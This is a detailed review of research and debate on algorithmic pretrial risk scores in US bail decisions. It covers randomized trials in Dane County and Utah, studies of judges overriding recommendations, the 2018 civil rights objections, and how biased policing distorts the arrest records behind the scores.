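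Simple before-and-after studies show larger increases. In Yakima County, Washington, the release rate rose from 53 percent of 250 cases before the changes to 73 percent of 250 cases after. It rose from 49 to 75 percent for Latino defendants and did not change significantly for white defendants. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the release rate for people charged with felonies rose from 72 to 81 percent, and the jail held about 1,700 fewer people a day. Both before and after the changes there, about 83 percent of released people were not arrested again. Judges in both counties had also cut back on secured money bail, which would raise release rates on its own.

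In Lucas County, Ohio, where New York's defenders had pointed to a rise in detention, the change in the release rate depends on the period studied. Christopher Lowenkamp, Matthew DeMichele and Lauren Klein Warren (2021) compared the three years before the county adopted the PSA with the four years after. The release rate was lowest, at 70 percent, right after adoption and rose above 80 percent by the end of the study, so data from only the first few months would have suggested that the reform increased detention.

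Rearrest in Lucas County fell from 20 to 15 percent and missed court dates from 30 to 24 percent. During the same years, though, the county booked almost 1,600 fewer people a year, with fewer minor charges and more serious ones, so the groups before and after were different. The researchers also could not replicate the results of a 2016 analysis of the county.

### What arrived with the score

Each of these places made other changes along with the score. New Jersey nearly abolished money bail, amended its constitution to allow preventive detention, created a statewide monitoring program, set a 48-hour deadline for most first release decisions, and gave defendants a statutory right to a speedy trial. Any of these could change the number of people in jail, and some work in opposite directions. A speedy trial shortens detention, while preventive detention keeps some people in jail who would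 previously have posted bail.

A comparison group solves only part of this problem. Suppose a county adopts a score and ends money bail for misdemeanors on the same day, and its release rate rises by ten percentage points while a neighboring county's rate stays flat. The comparison rules out a regional trend, such as a fall in crime. But because the neighbor adopted neither change, the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the score. More years of data or more neighbors like this one wouldn't show it either.

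APPR, which has reason to favor the PSA, acknowledges that most studies have not isolated its effect. The New Jersey courts face the same difficulty with amendments to the state's 2017 system. When legislators asked how well each amendment had worked, the Judiciary replied that there were "no known metrics" for measuring that.

Supporters of scores can reply that legislators and judges might never have accepted the other changes without the reassurance of a score. The Mecklenburg result fits that argument. But if a score helps mainly by making the other changes politically acceptable, a state willing to restrict money bail without a score could expect similar gains, as the Pretrial Justice Institute came to believe in 2020.

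A risk score usually reaches the judge with a recommendation. Kentucky's 2011 law gave judges both a forecast and a default decision, and either could have caused the brief rise in release without bail. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*, the economist Alex Albright points out that an algorithm can influence decisions through its recommendations, although people usually attribute its influence to its predictions. Albright uses Kentucky's records to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone by comparing defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Researchers can measure the combined effect of the score and recommendation on a judge by randomly assigning which cases come with a score and leaving every other rule unchanged, as Greiner and his colleagues did in Dane County, Wisconsin.

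## Do judges decide differently when they see a score?

Randomized trials in Dane County and in Utah found that judges change some decisions when they see PSA results. In both places, about 6 more decisions in every 100 matched the recommendation. This led to more releases without cash bail in Utah, where judges were stricter than the recommendations, but not in Dane County, where they were more lenient.

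### Odd and even case numbers

A court clerk in Dane County numbered new cases in sequence. Staff calculated PSA scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors could not time a case to get or avoid a printout.

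Whether a case number is odd or even has nothing to do with the defendant's record, charge or lawyer. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the printout, including things nobody recorded. Random assignment also separates the effect of the PSA from the effects of other reforms made around the same time. Dane County had shortened the time between arrest and first hearing in 2016, and Greiner and colleagues warned that this could distort a comparison of years before and after the PSA. But the new deadline applied to both odd and even cases, so it can't explain a difference between them.

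The method can't separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation, because the printout contained both. It could also miss part of the effect, because the same judges handled both groups. A judge who learned from the printouts to pay more attention to missed court dates might do so in the odd-numbered cases too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County cases to examine how such design features can change the estimated effect. If adopting the PSA changes a court's whole culture, as MDRC's researchers suspected in Mecklenburg County, the change would affect both groups and the trial would not detect it.

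### What changed in Dane County

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each case for two years. At these first hearings, judges called commissioners chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no money up front.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a rearrest score of 5, 58 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner did not have the printout, and 45 percent did when the commissioner had it. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 percent of these cases, while the share with higher bail hardly changed.

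People with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions, but in the early data, harsher decisions for other people offset this. Imai, Jiang and their coauthors analyzed 1,891 cases from the first year. Commissioners gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without a printout of the score and 705 of 948 cases with one, about 75 percent in both groups.

The PSA does not use gender, but in the first-year cases the printout seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and the cases included 400 women.

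The clearest early effect was on consistency. Greiner and his colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when commissioners had the printout. That could be a benefit, because a defendant's treatment can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Decisions in two similar cases matched 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate made both, but only about 55 percent of the time, close to chance, when different magistrates made them.

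But the changes in Dane County's bail decisions did not lead to better results. Across all scores, 28 percent of people in the printout group were arrested again before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial also found no significant change in violent rearrest, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, also supported the research, so the funder's interests would not explain this disappointing result.

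### Why the outcomes stayed the same

Danser and her colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County. People with higher failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with lower ones, and the pattern was similar for rearrest. Following the scores more closely can't do much good if they barely separate high-risk people from low-risk ones.

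The other is that bail itself did little to deter people from missing court or committing crimes. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees were "deterrable", meaning that the bail decision would change their behavior. Such a person might, for example, be arrested again after a signature bond but not after low cash bail.

Among 100 people with a rearrest score of 5, the printout led commissioners to require cash bail from about 13 more than they otherwise would have. If bail deterred 5 percent of those 13, it would have prevented less than one arrest. A more accurate formula wouldn't help much either, unless it could identify the few people whose behavior bail would change.

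The strictness of a bail decision also doesn't fully determine how long someone stays in jail. Some people pay the bail and leave. Others get a signature bond but stay in jail because another court or immigration officials have asked the jail to hold them.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the first-year cases to test whether the printout at least helped commissioners choose the right people for cash bail. They counted it as an error when a commissioner gave a signature bond to someone who then failed, or required cash from someone who would have done fine on a signature bond. The second kind of error is hard to measure because of the selective labels problem: nobody sees how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

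Random assignment avoids this problem. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released on a signature bond. If commissioners gave signature bonds to more of those people in one group, they must have wrongly required cash from fewer of them. In the first-year data, 52.4 percent of people without a printout got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1 percent of people with one. The share who got a signature bond and were arrested again was 22.4 percent without a printout and 21.3 percent with one. There was no significant improvement in accuracy.

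They also estimated that, for missed court dates and violent rearrest, following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the commissioners made, mainly by requiring cash bail when it wasn't needed. The researchers also tested a large language model, whose decisions were less accurate than the commissioners'.

### Utah's paper files

The lab ran another trial in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai and colleagues, June 2026) uses the trial's data mainly to illustrate a different kind of score that it proposes. It also reports what the judges decided in 9,855 cases, which include only each person's first arrest during the study.

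In the Utah trial, judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers on either side. They read the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest (usually a paragraph or two), and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a randomly chosen half of the defendants, the file also included the PSA results. The trial left out some people with out-of-state records because Utah's software could not read those records.

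Judges released 18.3 percent of people on recognizance without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and 23.6 percent with it. Each group had about 5,000 people, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even when the PSA results favored release on recognizance, judges usually didn't grant it. They did so in about 20 percent of these cases when they hadn't seen the results and 28 percent when they had.

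The table compares the Utah trial with the first-year data from Dane County. Several of its figures are sums of categories that the researchers report.

| Share of cases | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was release without cash | 64% | 65% |
| Judge released without cash, PSA not shown | 75% | 18% |
| Judge released without cash, PSA shown | 74% | 24% |
| Decision matched recommendation, PSA not shown | 70% | 42% |
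| Decision matched recommendation, PSA shown | 76% | 48% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but Dane County's commissioners released people without cash more often than recommended, while Utah's judges did so much less often than recommended. The PSA results moved decisions in both places toward the recommendations by about the same amount, 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and 6 in Utah. An instrument may therefore increase release in one court and leave it unchanged, or even reduce it, in another. A county could roughly predict the effect by comparing its planned decision framework with what its judges already do.

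The extra releases in Utah do not seem to have led to much more crime. Combining the paper's rearrest rates shows that about 16 percent of the group without the PSA and about 17 percent of the group with it were arrested or cited again within two years, a difference small enough to be chance. "Release" here means only that the judge required no cash. Some people counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, and some people who got cash bail were released later.

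These trials are part of a series with similar designs, and the lab planned another in Polk and Linn counties, Iowa. Danser and her colleagues told Dane County they would report combined results and check whether weak scores and ineffective bail also explain the outcomes elsewhere. No combined report appears to be public yet.

### Which overrides help?

In both trials, judges often departed from the recommendations. When they did, they may have used information that the formula lacks, or brought back the biases it was meant to limit.

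In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city had its own instrument, which recommended detention for anyone with the highest rearrest score. Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They released 54 percent of the people the instrument recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing, in some cases by setting bail that the person did not pay.

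The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Judges who release more people usually see more of them fail, so comparing failure rates alone would make lenient judges look unskilled. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how many would have failed if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

The judge had jailed some of those 80 people, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, the researchers could compare failure rates among low-scoring defendants under stricter and more lenient judges, then extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who released all of them.

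By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Overall, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

These figures depend on extending the trend correctly. Under only the most optimistic or most pessimistic assumption about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But several ways of extending the trend gave similar results, as did separate analyses of missed court dates and new arrests.

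The most accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't include. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The most accurate judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to order treatment or counseling. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar political affiliations and years of experience.

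The less accurate judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, and became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

The algorithm beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, while the PSA's recommendations did worse than Dane County's commissioners, but the two studies test different things. Angelova and her coauthors hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well the algorithm and the judges rank defendants. The Dane County reanalysis also counts the consequences of where the framework sets the threshold between a signature bond and cash bail, which was stricter than the commissioners' own. The hearings differed too. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before hearing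 from anyone, while Dane County's commissioners sometimes heard from defense lawyers about a person's job, family and ties to the area.

Some apparent mistakes by judges may also reflect gaps in the data. Manchanda and her colleagues found that simple rules accounted for most of the Harris County magistrates' decisions, but 2 to 33 percent of cases did not fit, depending on the magistrate. They read the files for a sample of those cases, and every case involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or a detail from the hearing that the data left out.

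### Why follow a recommendation, and for whom?

A judge might follow a recommendation because it contains useful information, or because it offers protection from blame if something goes wrong. Kentucky's 2011 law, which made release without money bail the default for defendants with low and moderate scores, helps separate these reasons. Pretrial officers could already tell judges the risk level by phone, and the law did not change the formula, so the main change was the recommendation.

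In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) finds that these defendants' rate of release without money bail, initially 31 percent, then rose by 15 percentage points relative to that of high-risk defendants. Part of the increase could be because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for people just below the high-risk cutoff, few of whom had been released this way before.

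Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors at all. These people were obviously low-risk, so judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level. Albright's explanation is that the law protected judges from blame, because if a released person committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. The data fit this explanation but do not record what judges were thinking.

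A recommendation can also make it easier for judges to justify jailing people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang find that just before a reelection vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

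Kentucky's judges could still override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk", and they did so more often over time. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal group, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points after the law, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

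White defendants gained more than Black defendants with the same scores. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), attributes this mainly to differences between judges. Judges who handled more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation for defendants of either race. For Black defendants as a group, the result may be similar to what happens when a judge treats defendants differently because of race, but training judges to treat their own defendants equally would do little to reduce the part of the gap that comes from differences between judges.

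There is also some evidence that judges read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept described a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. The 2025 version of Albright's paper focuses on the overall effect of recommendations, so the racial findings come from the earlier work.

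### Blind deference or neglect?

Critics of scores worry that judges will defer to them without thinking, while supporters worry that judges will ignore them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, approved the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. That discretion would offer little protection if judges followed scores automatically. Counties would also have little reason to pay for scores that judges ignored entirely.

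The evidence suggests that judges are more likely to neglect risk scores than to defer to them blindly. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often overrode the scores and showed no sign of relying on them too heavily. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, where judges use risk scores in sentencing, the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

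The review covers mostly US studies of only a few instruments, and its randomized evidence comes from Dane County's early data, without the Utah results. It also cites a combined analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In Utah, release on recognizance rose by about 5 percentage points when judges saw the PSA results, while Dane County's overall rate of release without cash stayed at about 75 percent in the early data. Utah judges who saw the results still rejected nearly three-quarters of the recommendations for release on recognizance.

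Small average effects can also hide large differences between judges, since some may defer to the score almost completely while others ignore it. *Ghosting the Machine*, a 2023 study of judicial resistance to a risk instrument, notes that Virginia judges differed widely in their attitudes toward risk assessment and in how far they followed it.

These differences make it hard to write a good rule about overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, requiring judges to follow the algorithm would probably have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best tenth. The court could not easily have exempted the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

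## Why did civil rights groups reject risk scores?

In July 2018, more than 100 civil rights, technology and community groups urged courts to reconsider their use of risk scores. A year earlier, some of the same groups, including the NAACP and the ACLU, had backed the federal bill to replace money bail with scores. They still wanted to end money bail, but now argued that courts could do so without scores. They feared that scores would give judges new reasons to jail people and to supervise those they released.

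### The July 2018 statement

The signers wanted courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people before trial, without using risk scores. Detention would be a last resort, after a full adversarial hearing. Their statement, online as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, lists 119 signers, including about 20 bail funds, which post bail for people who can't afford it, and public defenders from Brooklyn and Philadelphia. Some other groups working to end money bail disagreed with the statement, as Route Fifty noted in *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018).

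Many courts already used scores, so the signers also set out six principles for those that kept them:

1. The instrument must help reduce unwarranted racial disparities, and no racial group may bear an undue share of its errors.
2. It may recommend immediate release or a hearing, but never detention. In most cases it must lead to release on recognizance.
3. Courts may impose detention or supervision only after an individual hearing. To detain someone, the prosecution must prove a risk of intentional flight or a credible danger to a specific person, by clear and convincing evidence.
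4. The public must be able to inspect the code, data, weights and cutoffs. Defense lawyers must be able to challenge any part of a client's score.
5. The score must express the chance of success, not failure, and cover only the period before the case ends.
6. A funded community board must oversee the instrument, and independent data scientists must recheck it at least once a year. Together with elected officials, the board should be able to suspend it.

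Under the second principle, a court must also stop using an instrument that does not "by itself" produce a measurable, independently audited fall in the number of people detained, and can resume only after recalibrating it to reduce detention. This test is hard to meet because most places adopted a score along with other changes and never measured its separate effect. A court would need a randomized trial like the one in Dane County, where the PSA would have failed the test because days in jail did not change significantly.

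The PSA meets some of the other demands. Its formula is public, and some California counties present its scores as success rates. But New Jersey's decision framework, which can recommend against release, violates the second principle. New Orleans comes closer to what the signers wanted, because a top rearrest score there leads to a detention hearing.

The signers did not all interpret the principles the same way. In a news release from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Mark Houldin of Philadelphia's public defender office said the principles described limited circumstances in which a risk assessment tool could help reduce jailing. Vanita Gupta, who led the conference's education fund, was more skeptical: "we can't simply end money bail and replace it with risk assessments."

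### Why scores looked like a bad trade

Judges have long used unaffordable bail to hold people they consider dangerous, without a detention hearing and with little chance of appeal. Supporters of scores hoped to bring those decisions into the open. The signers worried that scores would instead make it look scientific to detain people as dangerous. They argued that bail historically existed only to get people back to court, so an instrument didn't need to forecast arrests.

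They also argued that no formula can determine how much risk justifies jail, because that is a political choice. Whoever draws the line between "medium" and "high" risk makes part of that choice, and a judge who sees only the label may mistake it for a research finding. So the signers wanted courts to drop the "high risk" label. They added that judges did not need to see scores that did not support release, since such a score should only trigger a hearing.

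David Robinson of Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, urged people to ask, "risk of what?" The instruments use facts such as missed court dates and failed drug tests, and he warned that judges might imagine the results predict whether someone will flee or hurt another person.

Scores could also lead to more supervision, since in most decision frameworks a higher score brings more check-ins or closer monitoring. The signers wanted courts to reserve electronic monitoring for people they could otherwise lawfully detain. Part of what they feared has happened in New Jersey, where pretrial monitoring has grown sharply, though largely because cases are taking longer. Some of the people monitored might otherwise have been in jail.

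The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund supported the groups' case with figures from its own clients. New York City's instrument had rated 88 percent of them moderate or high risk and had not recommended their release, yet 95 percent of all clients made every court date. Even if every client who missed court was in the higher-risk group, about 94 percent of that group made every date. These figures are good evidence that many people could safely go home despite their scores. They are weaker evidence that the instrument ranked people badly, because the fund connected clients with social services and may have chosen people who were likely to return.

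The signers also objected that biased policing distorts the records used to calculate the scores. They preferred reforms that don't require predicting each person's behavior, such as making fewer arrests and allowing detention in fewer kinds of cases. In a later brief on the civil rights objections, Robinson and Koepke (2021) likewise argued that governments have powerful ways to change the pretrial system with or without risk assessment instruments.

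### The Arnold Foundation's reply

The PSA's funder, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), responded on July 31. It objected to the Leadership Conference's suggestion that courts could use instruments to "defer the responsibility" for deciding whom to detain. It replied that judges still make the decision and may ignore the score. The foundation agreed with the signers that courts should limit detention, that instruments should be transparent, and that reform requires more than a score. But it announced a national project to support wide adoption of the PSA, and it did not address the proposal to withdraw instruments that fail to reduce jailing.

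A score can do harm even though judges remain in charge, as the foundation said, and often reject recommendations. In Dane County, the PSA results led commissioners to require cash bail from some people they would otherwise have released without it.

The foundation also cited unnamed early research as evidence that such instruments can reduce detention, address racial disparities and increase public safety. The Dane County trial, which was under way at the time, later found no significant improvement in any of the three.

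### The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal

The Pretrial Justice Institute (PJI), an influential nonprofit in Baltimore, had advocated risk scores for years and helped them spread to most states, according to Simonite's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (2020). PJI published a review of the research, Mamalian's *State of the Science of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2011), with funding from the Justice Department.

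The Pretrial Justice Institute (PJI) changed its position on risk assessment tools on February 7, 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) explains that PJI had expected research-based tools to lower jail populations, reduce racial disparities and keep communities safer. Most released people return to court without a new arrest, and PJI thought data showing this would persuade judges to release more people without money bail. Some places did release many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. PJI's staff had heard civil rights groups' objections about three years earlier, but admitted that they had been too focused on fighting the existing system to listen.

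PJI had always opposed using scores to decide whom to detain. It now also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. It still supported detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and it offered to keep working with courts that used scores, especially those that had adopted them at its urging.

The Pretrial Justice Institute (PJI) made the longer argument in November, in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). PJI pointed out that an instrument treats someone who misses court because they can't afford the bus the same as someone who leaves the state to avoid trial. It cited data showing that only 3 percent of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later. In Kentucky, the PSA's failure-to-appear score had an AUC of 0.644, which measures how well it predicts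 missed court dates of any kind, not deliberate flight specifically.

PJI also had evidence to support the fear that courts would use scores to justify detention. In its 2019 survey, 73 percent of counties with an instrument reported using it to decide whether to release or detain people. Virginia's framework, as presented to a stakeholder group in June 2018, recommended detention for everyone in the highest of six risk levels, even people charged with a nonviolent misdemeanor.

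PJI argued that no research shows which supervision conditions suit people with which scores. Each added condition is another rule that a released person can be sent back to jail for breaking. Most counties that offered pretrial services also charged fees for some of them. PJI also objected to the colors of some grids, such as Denver's, which marked maximum supervision in red.

A defendant's risk label also depends on local choices. PJI listed 18 California counties using Virginia's instrument, 17 using Ohio's and 10 using COMPAS, the PSA or a tool of their own. Two people with similar records who were arrested a few miles apart could therefore get different treatment.

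PJI went too far in suggesting that supervision would nearly disappear if courts imposed only proven conditions, since there is some evidence that supervision helps higher-risk people get to court. The evidence that it prevents arrests is weaker. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies' *Pretrial Standards* (2024) cites an Arnold Ventures study in which people supervised for 180 days were more likely to avoid arrest. But an arrest can end supervision early, so the people who completed 180 days may have been less likely to be arrested anyway.

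### What should scores replace?

NAPSA (2020) took the opposite position six days after PJI's reversal, announcing that its new standards would recommend both banning money bail and using risk assessments. It did not name PJI, but argued that risk assessments are critical for discussing bias in local bail decisions and finding ways to address it.

James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan answered PJI's November paper in an open letter. Eighteen other scholars endorsed the letter, including Sandra Mayson, whose article on bias PJI had cited in support of its position. The following October, a Utah court committee put both documents on the agenda for its annual review of the PSA. The Utah Judicial Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2021) reproduces them.

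The letter mainly argues that critics should compare scores with unaided judges, not with perfection. Most state laws and bail schedules already require judges to consider facts such as the charge, criminal record and past missed court dates. If bias in those facts is a reason to reject scores, it should also be a reason to keep the facts from judges. The researchers asked, "What would pretrial decisions be based on?" A formula at least lets anyone see how much weight each fact gets and change it.

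PJI had partly anticipated this argument. In its November paper, it conceded that judges who weigh the same facts by intuition will reproduce the same problems less transparently. It proposed making far fewer people eligible for detention and giving those still eligible a thorough hearing. Austin, Desmarais and Monahan agreed with that goal but thought scores could help achieve it.

Comparing risk scores with unaided judges is right wherever the law still requires a judge to predict. But legislators can remove the need for a prediction by requiring release on some charges, as New York's defenders had proposed. Evidence that a formula outperforms a judge doesn't show that it outperforms such a rule. In the published version of their letter, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin acknowledge that there is little research on some other alternatives, such as free bus passes or childcare at court.

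The two sides also disagreed about whether instruments can predict violence, although their evidence is compatible. PJI noted that more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for violence while on release. The researchers replied that instruments predict violent arrests much better than chance. If 2 percent of all released people were arrested for violence, and 6 percent of those with a flag were, the flag would identify a group with three times the average risk, but 94 percent of that group would not be arrested for violence.

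The researchers rejected the claim that scores increase detention, citing the New Jersey and Mecklenburg County evaluations among others, though both places introduced other reforms along with the score. They said that where release had not increased, judges were often unwilling to release people whatever their scores. The formula may not be at fault in those cases, but a county deciding whether to adopt one still has to consider how its own judges will use it.

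Austin, Desmarais and Monahan also misdescribed some of PJI's evidence on race. They claimed in their letter that PJI relied on a single study, a 2016 investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, by the news organization ProPublica. None of the 33 endnotes in PJI's November paper cites that investigation. For its claim about biased high-risk labels, PJI cited a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City. In the published version of their letter, they dropped the claim about PJI and wrote only that concerns about racial bias "often center around" ProPublica's work.

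NAPSA repeats the error in its 2024 standards, which call ProPublica's study the only empirical source for claims of inherent racial bias. Yet in its own research review from the same year, NAPSA counted 16 validation studies that tested for racial bias or disparities, four of which found them.

### Where the groups stand now

The two sides have moved closer together on detention. NAPSA still recommends instruments, which it has renamed "pretrial outcome assessments", and calls demands to abolish them misinformed. But it now says that courts should never use them to jail people or to add onerous conditions such as electronic monitoring. The PSA's current publisher also tells courts to leave detention out of the grid.

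The Leadership Conference still has the 2018 statement on its website, and in 2021 it repeated its opposition to scores before a House subcommittee. PJI keeps its November 2020 paper online, on a page titled *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, but it has little capacity left to campaign.

On April 22, 2025, the Justice Department ended a $1 million grant for PJI's work with judges, saying that it no longer served the department's goals or priorities (Pretrial Justice Institute, 2025). PJI submitted more than 20 other funding proposals over nine months without success. That November, its executive director announced a "generative pause" in *Under Attack but Not Defeated* (Marroquín, 2025). The four remaining staff members would go part-time, finish two projects by early 2026, and keep the organization going as volunteers until it could raise more money.

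## Do scores carry past policing into new decisions?

Civil rights groups objected that biased policing distorts the records behind a score. Policing affects the formula's inputs, such as past convictions and pending charges. It also affects rearrest, the outcome researchers use to build and check the formula. When the inputs and the outcome are biased in the same direction, the usual checks can't reveal the bias. The size of the distortion depends on the offense. The evidence is strong for drug crimes, while arrests for serious violence match victims' accounts fairly well.

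### Two neighborhoods with the same crime rate

Suppose a county releases 1,000 defendants from Eastside and 1,000 from Westside, and 20 percent of each group commit a new crime before trial. Police patrol Westside more heavily, so they catch a larger share of the offenders there.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit a new crime | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
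| Share of those offenders arrested | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded rearrests | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) |

A researcher building a score sees only the rearrests. If the formula includes neighborhood, or a fact closely correlated with it, it will rate Westside defendants twice as risky. The researcher then tests the score on the next year's defendants. Policing has not changed, so the rearrest rates are again 6 and 12 percent, which match the score's predictions.

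The calibration is perfect. A score based on neighborhood alone would also have an AUC of 0.59 for rearrest, which the field usually labels fair. Its AUC for actual crime would be 0.5, the same as guessing, because people from Westside are no more likely to offend.

The same two rearrest rates would also appear if police caught 60 percent of offenders everywhere and the true crime rates were 10 percent in Eastside and 20 percent in Westside, and in that case the score would be right. A researcher can't tell from arrest records which explanation is true. More data would only make the estimates of the two rearrest rates more precise.

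The check can even mislead a researcher. If the formula gave everyone the same score, Westside defendants would still have twice as many rearrests, and the score would look too lenient toward them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) warn in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that trying to remove bias using only rearrest data may make it worse. The Kentucky finding that Black and white defendants with the same PSA score fail at nearly the same rate has the same limit, as far as it concerns rearrest.

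The gap between crime and arrest is large enough to allow many such errors. In 2017, police made arrests for 45.6 percent of the violent offenses they knew about and 17.6 percent of the property offenses, according to FBI figures cited in Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019).

### The same record can mean different conduct

The PSA does not use neighborhood, but a criminal record can carry some of the same information. At the arrest rates in the example, someone who commits ten crimes can expect three arrests in Eastside and six in Westside. Those arrests can lead to convictions, jail sentences and pending charges, all of which add points. The pending charge, which is heavily weighted, is especially sensitive to policing because it requires no conviction. Missed court dates seem to depend less on the police, but someone the police charge more often has more court dates to miss.

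People in Eastside commit about seven crimes on average for every two arrests, and people in Westside about three. A formula that counts arrests gives the same points to a person with two arrests in either place, although the one from Eastside has probably committed more crimes. Mayson, a law professor, describes seeing this problem as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests meant little, while the same record was a bad sign in a white man. A formula that ignores race would treat the two men as equally risky.

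*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding where each person lives to the formula, in order to discount records from heavily policed areas, can have the opposite effect. Among people with the same record, those from the heavily policed area have probably committed fewer crimes, so a formula that predicted crime would lower their scores. But a formula trained on arrests will raise their scores, because they face a higher chance of arrest.

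Their general rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is linked to more arrests but less crime, or to fewer arrests but more crime. In their simulations, adding neighborhood always improved forecasts of arrest, but it made forecasts of crime worse when neighborhood had little effect on offending and better when the effect was large. To apply the rule, a researcher therefore needs to know how the input relates to crime, which arrest records don't show.

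### How far do arrests depart from offending?

Drug offenses provide the clearest evidence, because people can be surveyed about their own behavior. In a national survey from 2015 to 2019, Black respondents reported the least illicit drug use and drug selling but had significantly higher odds of arrest (Rouhani, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Epidemiology of drug arrests in the United States*). Some people surely hide illegal behavior from surveys, but that would explain the pattern only if Black respondents hid much more than others did.

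In a Seattle study that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite, researchers used direct observation as well as surveys to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

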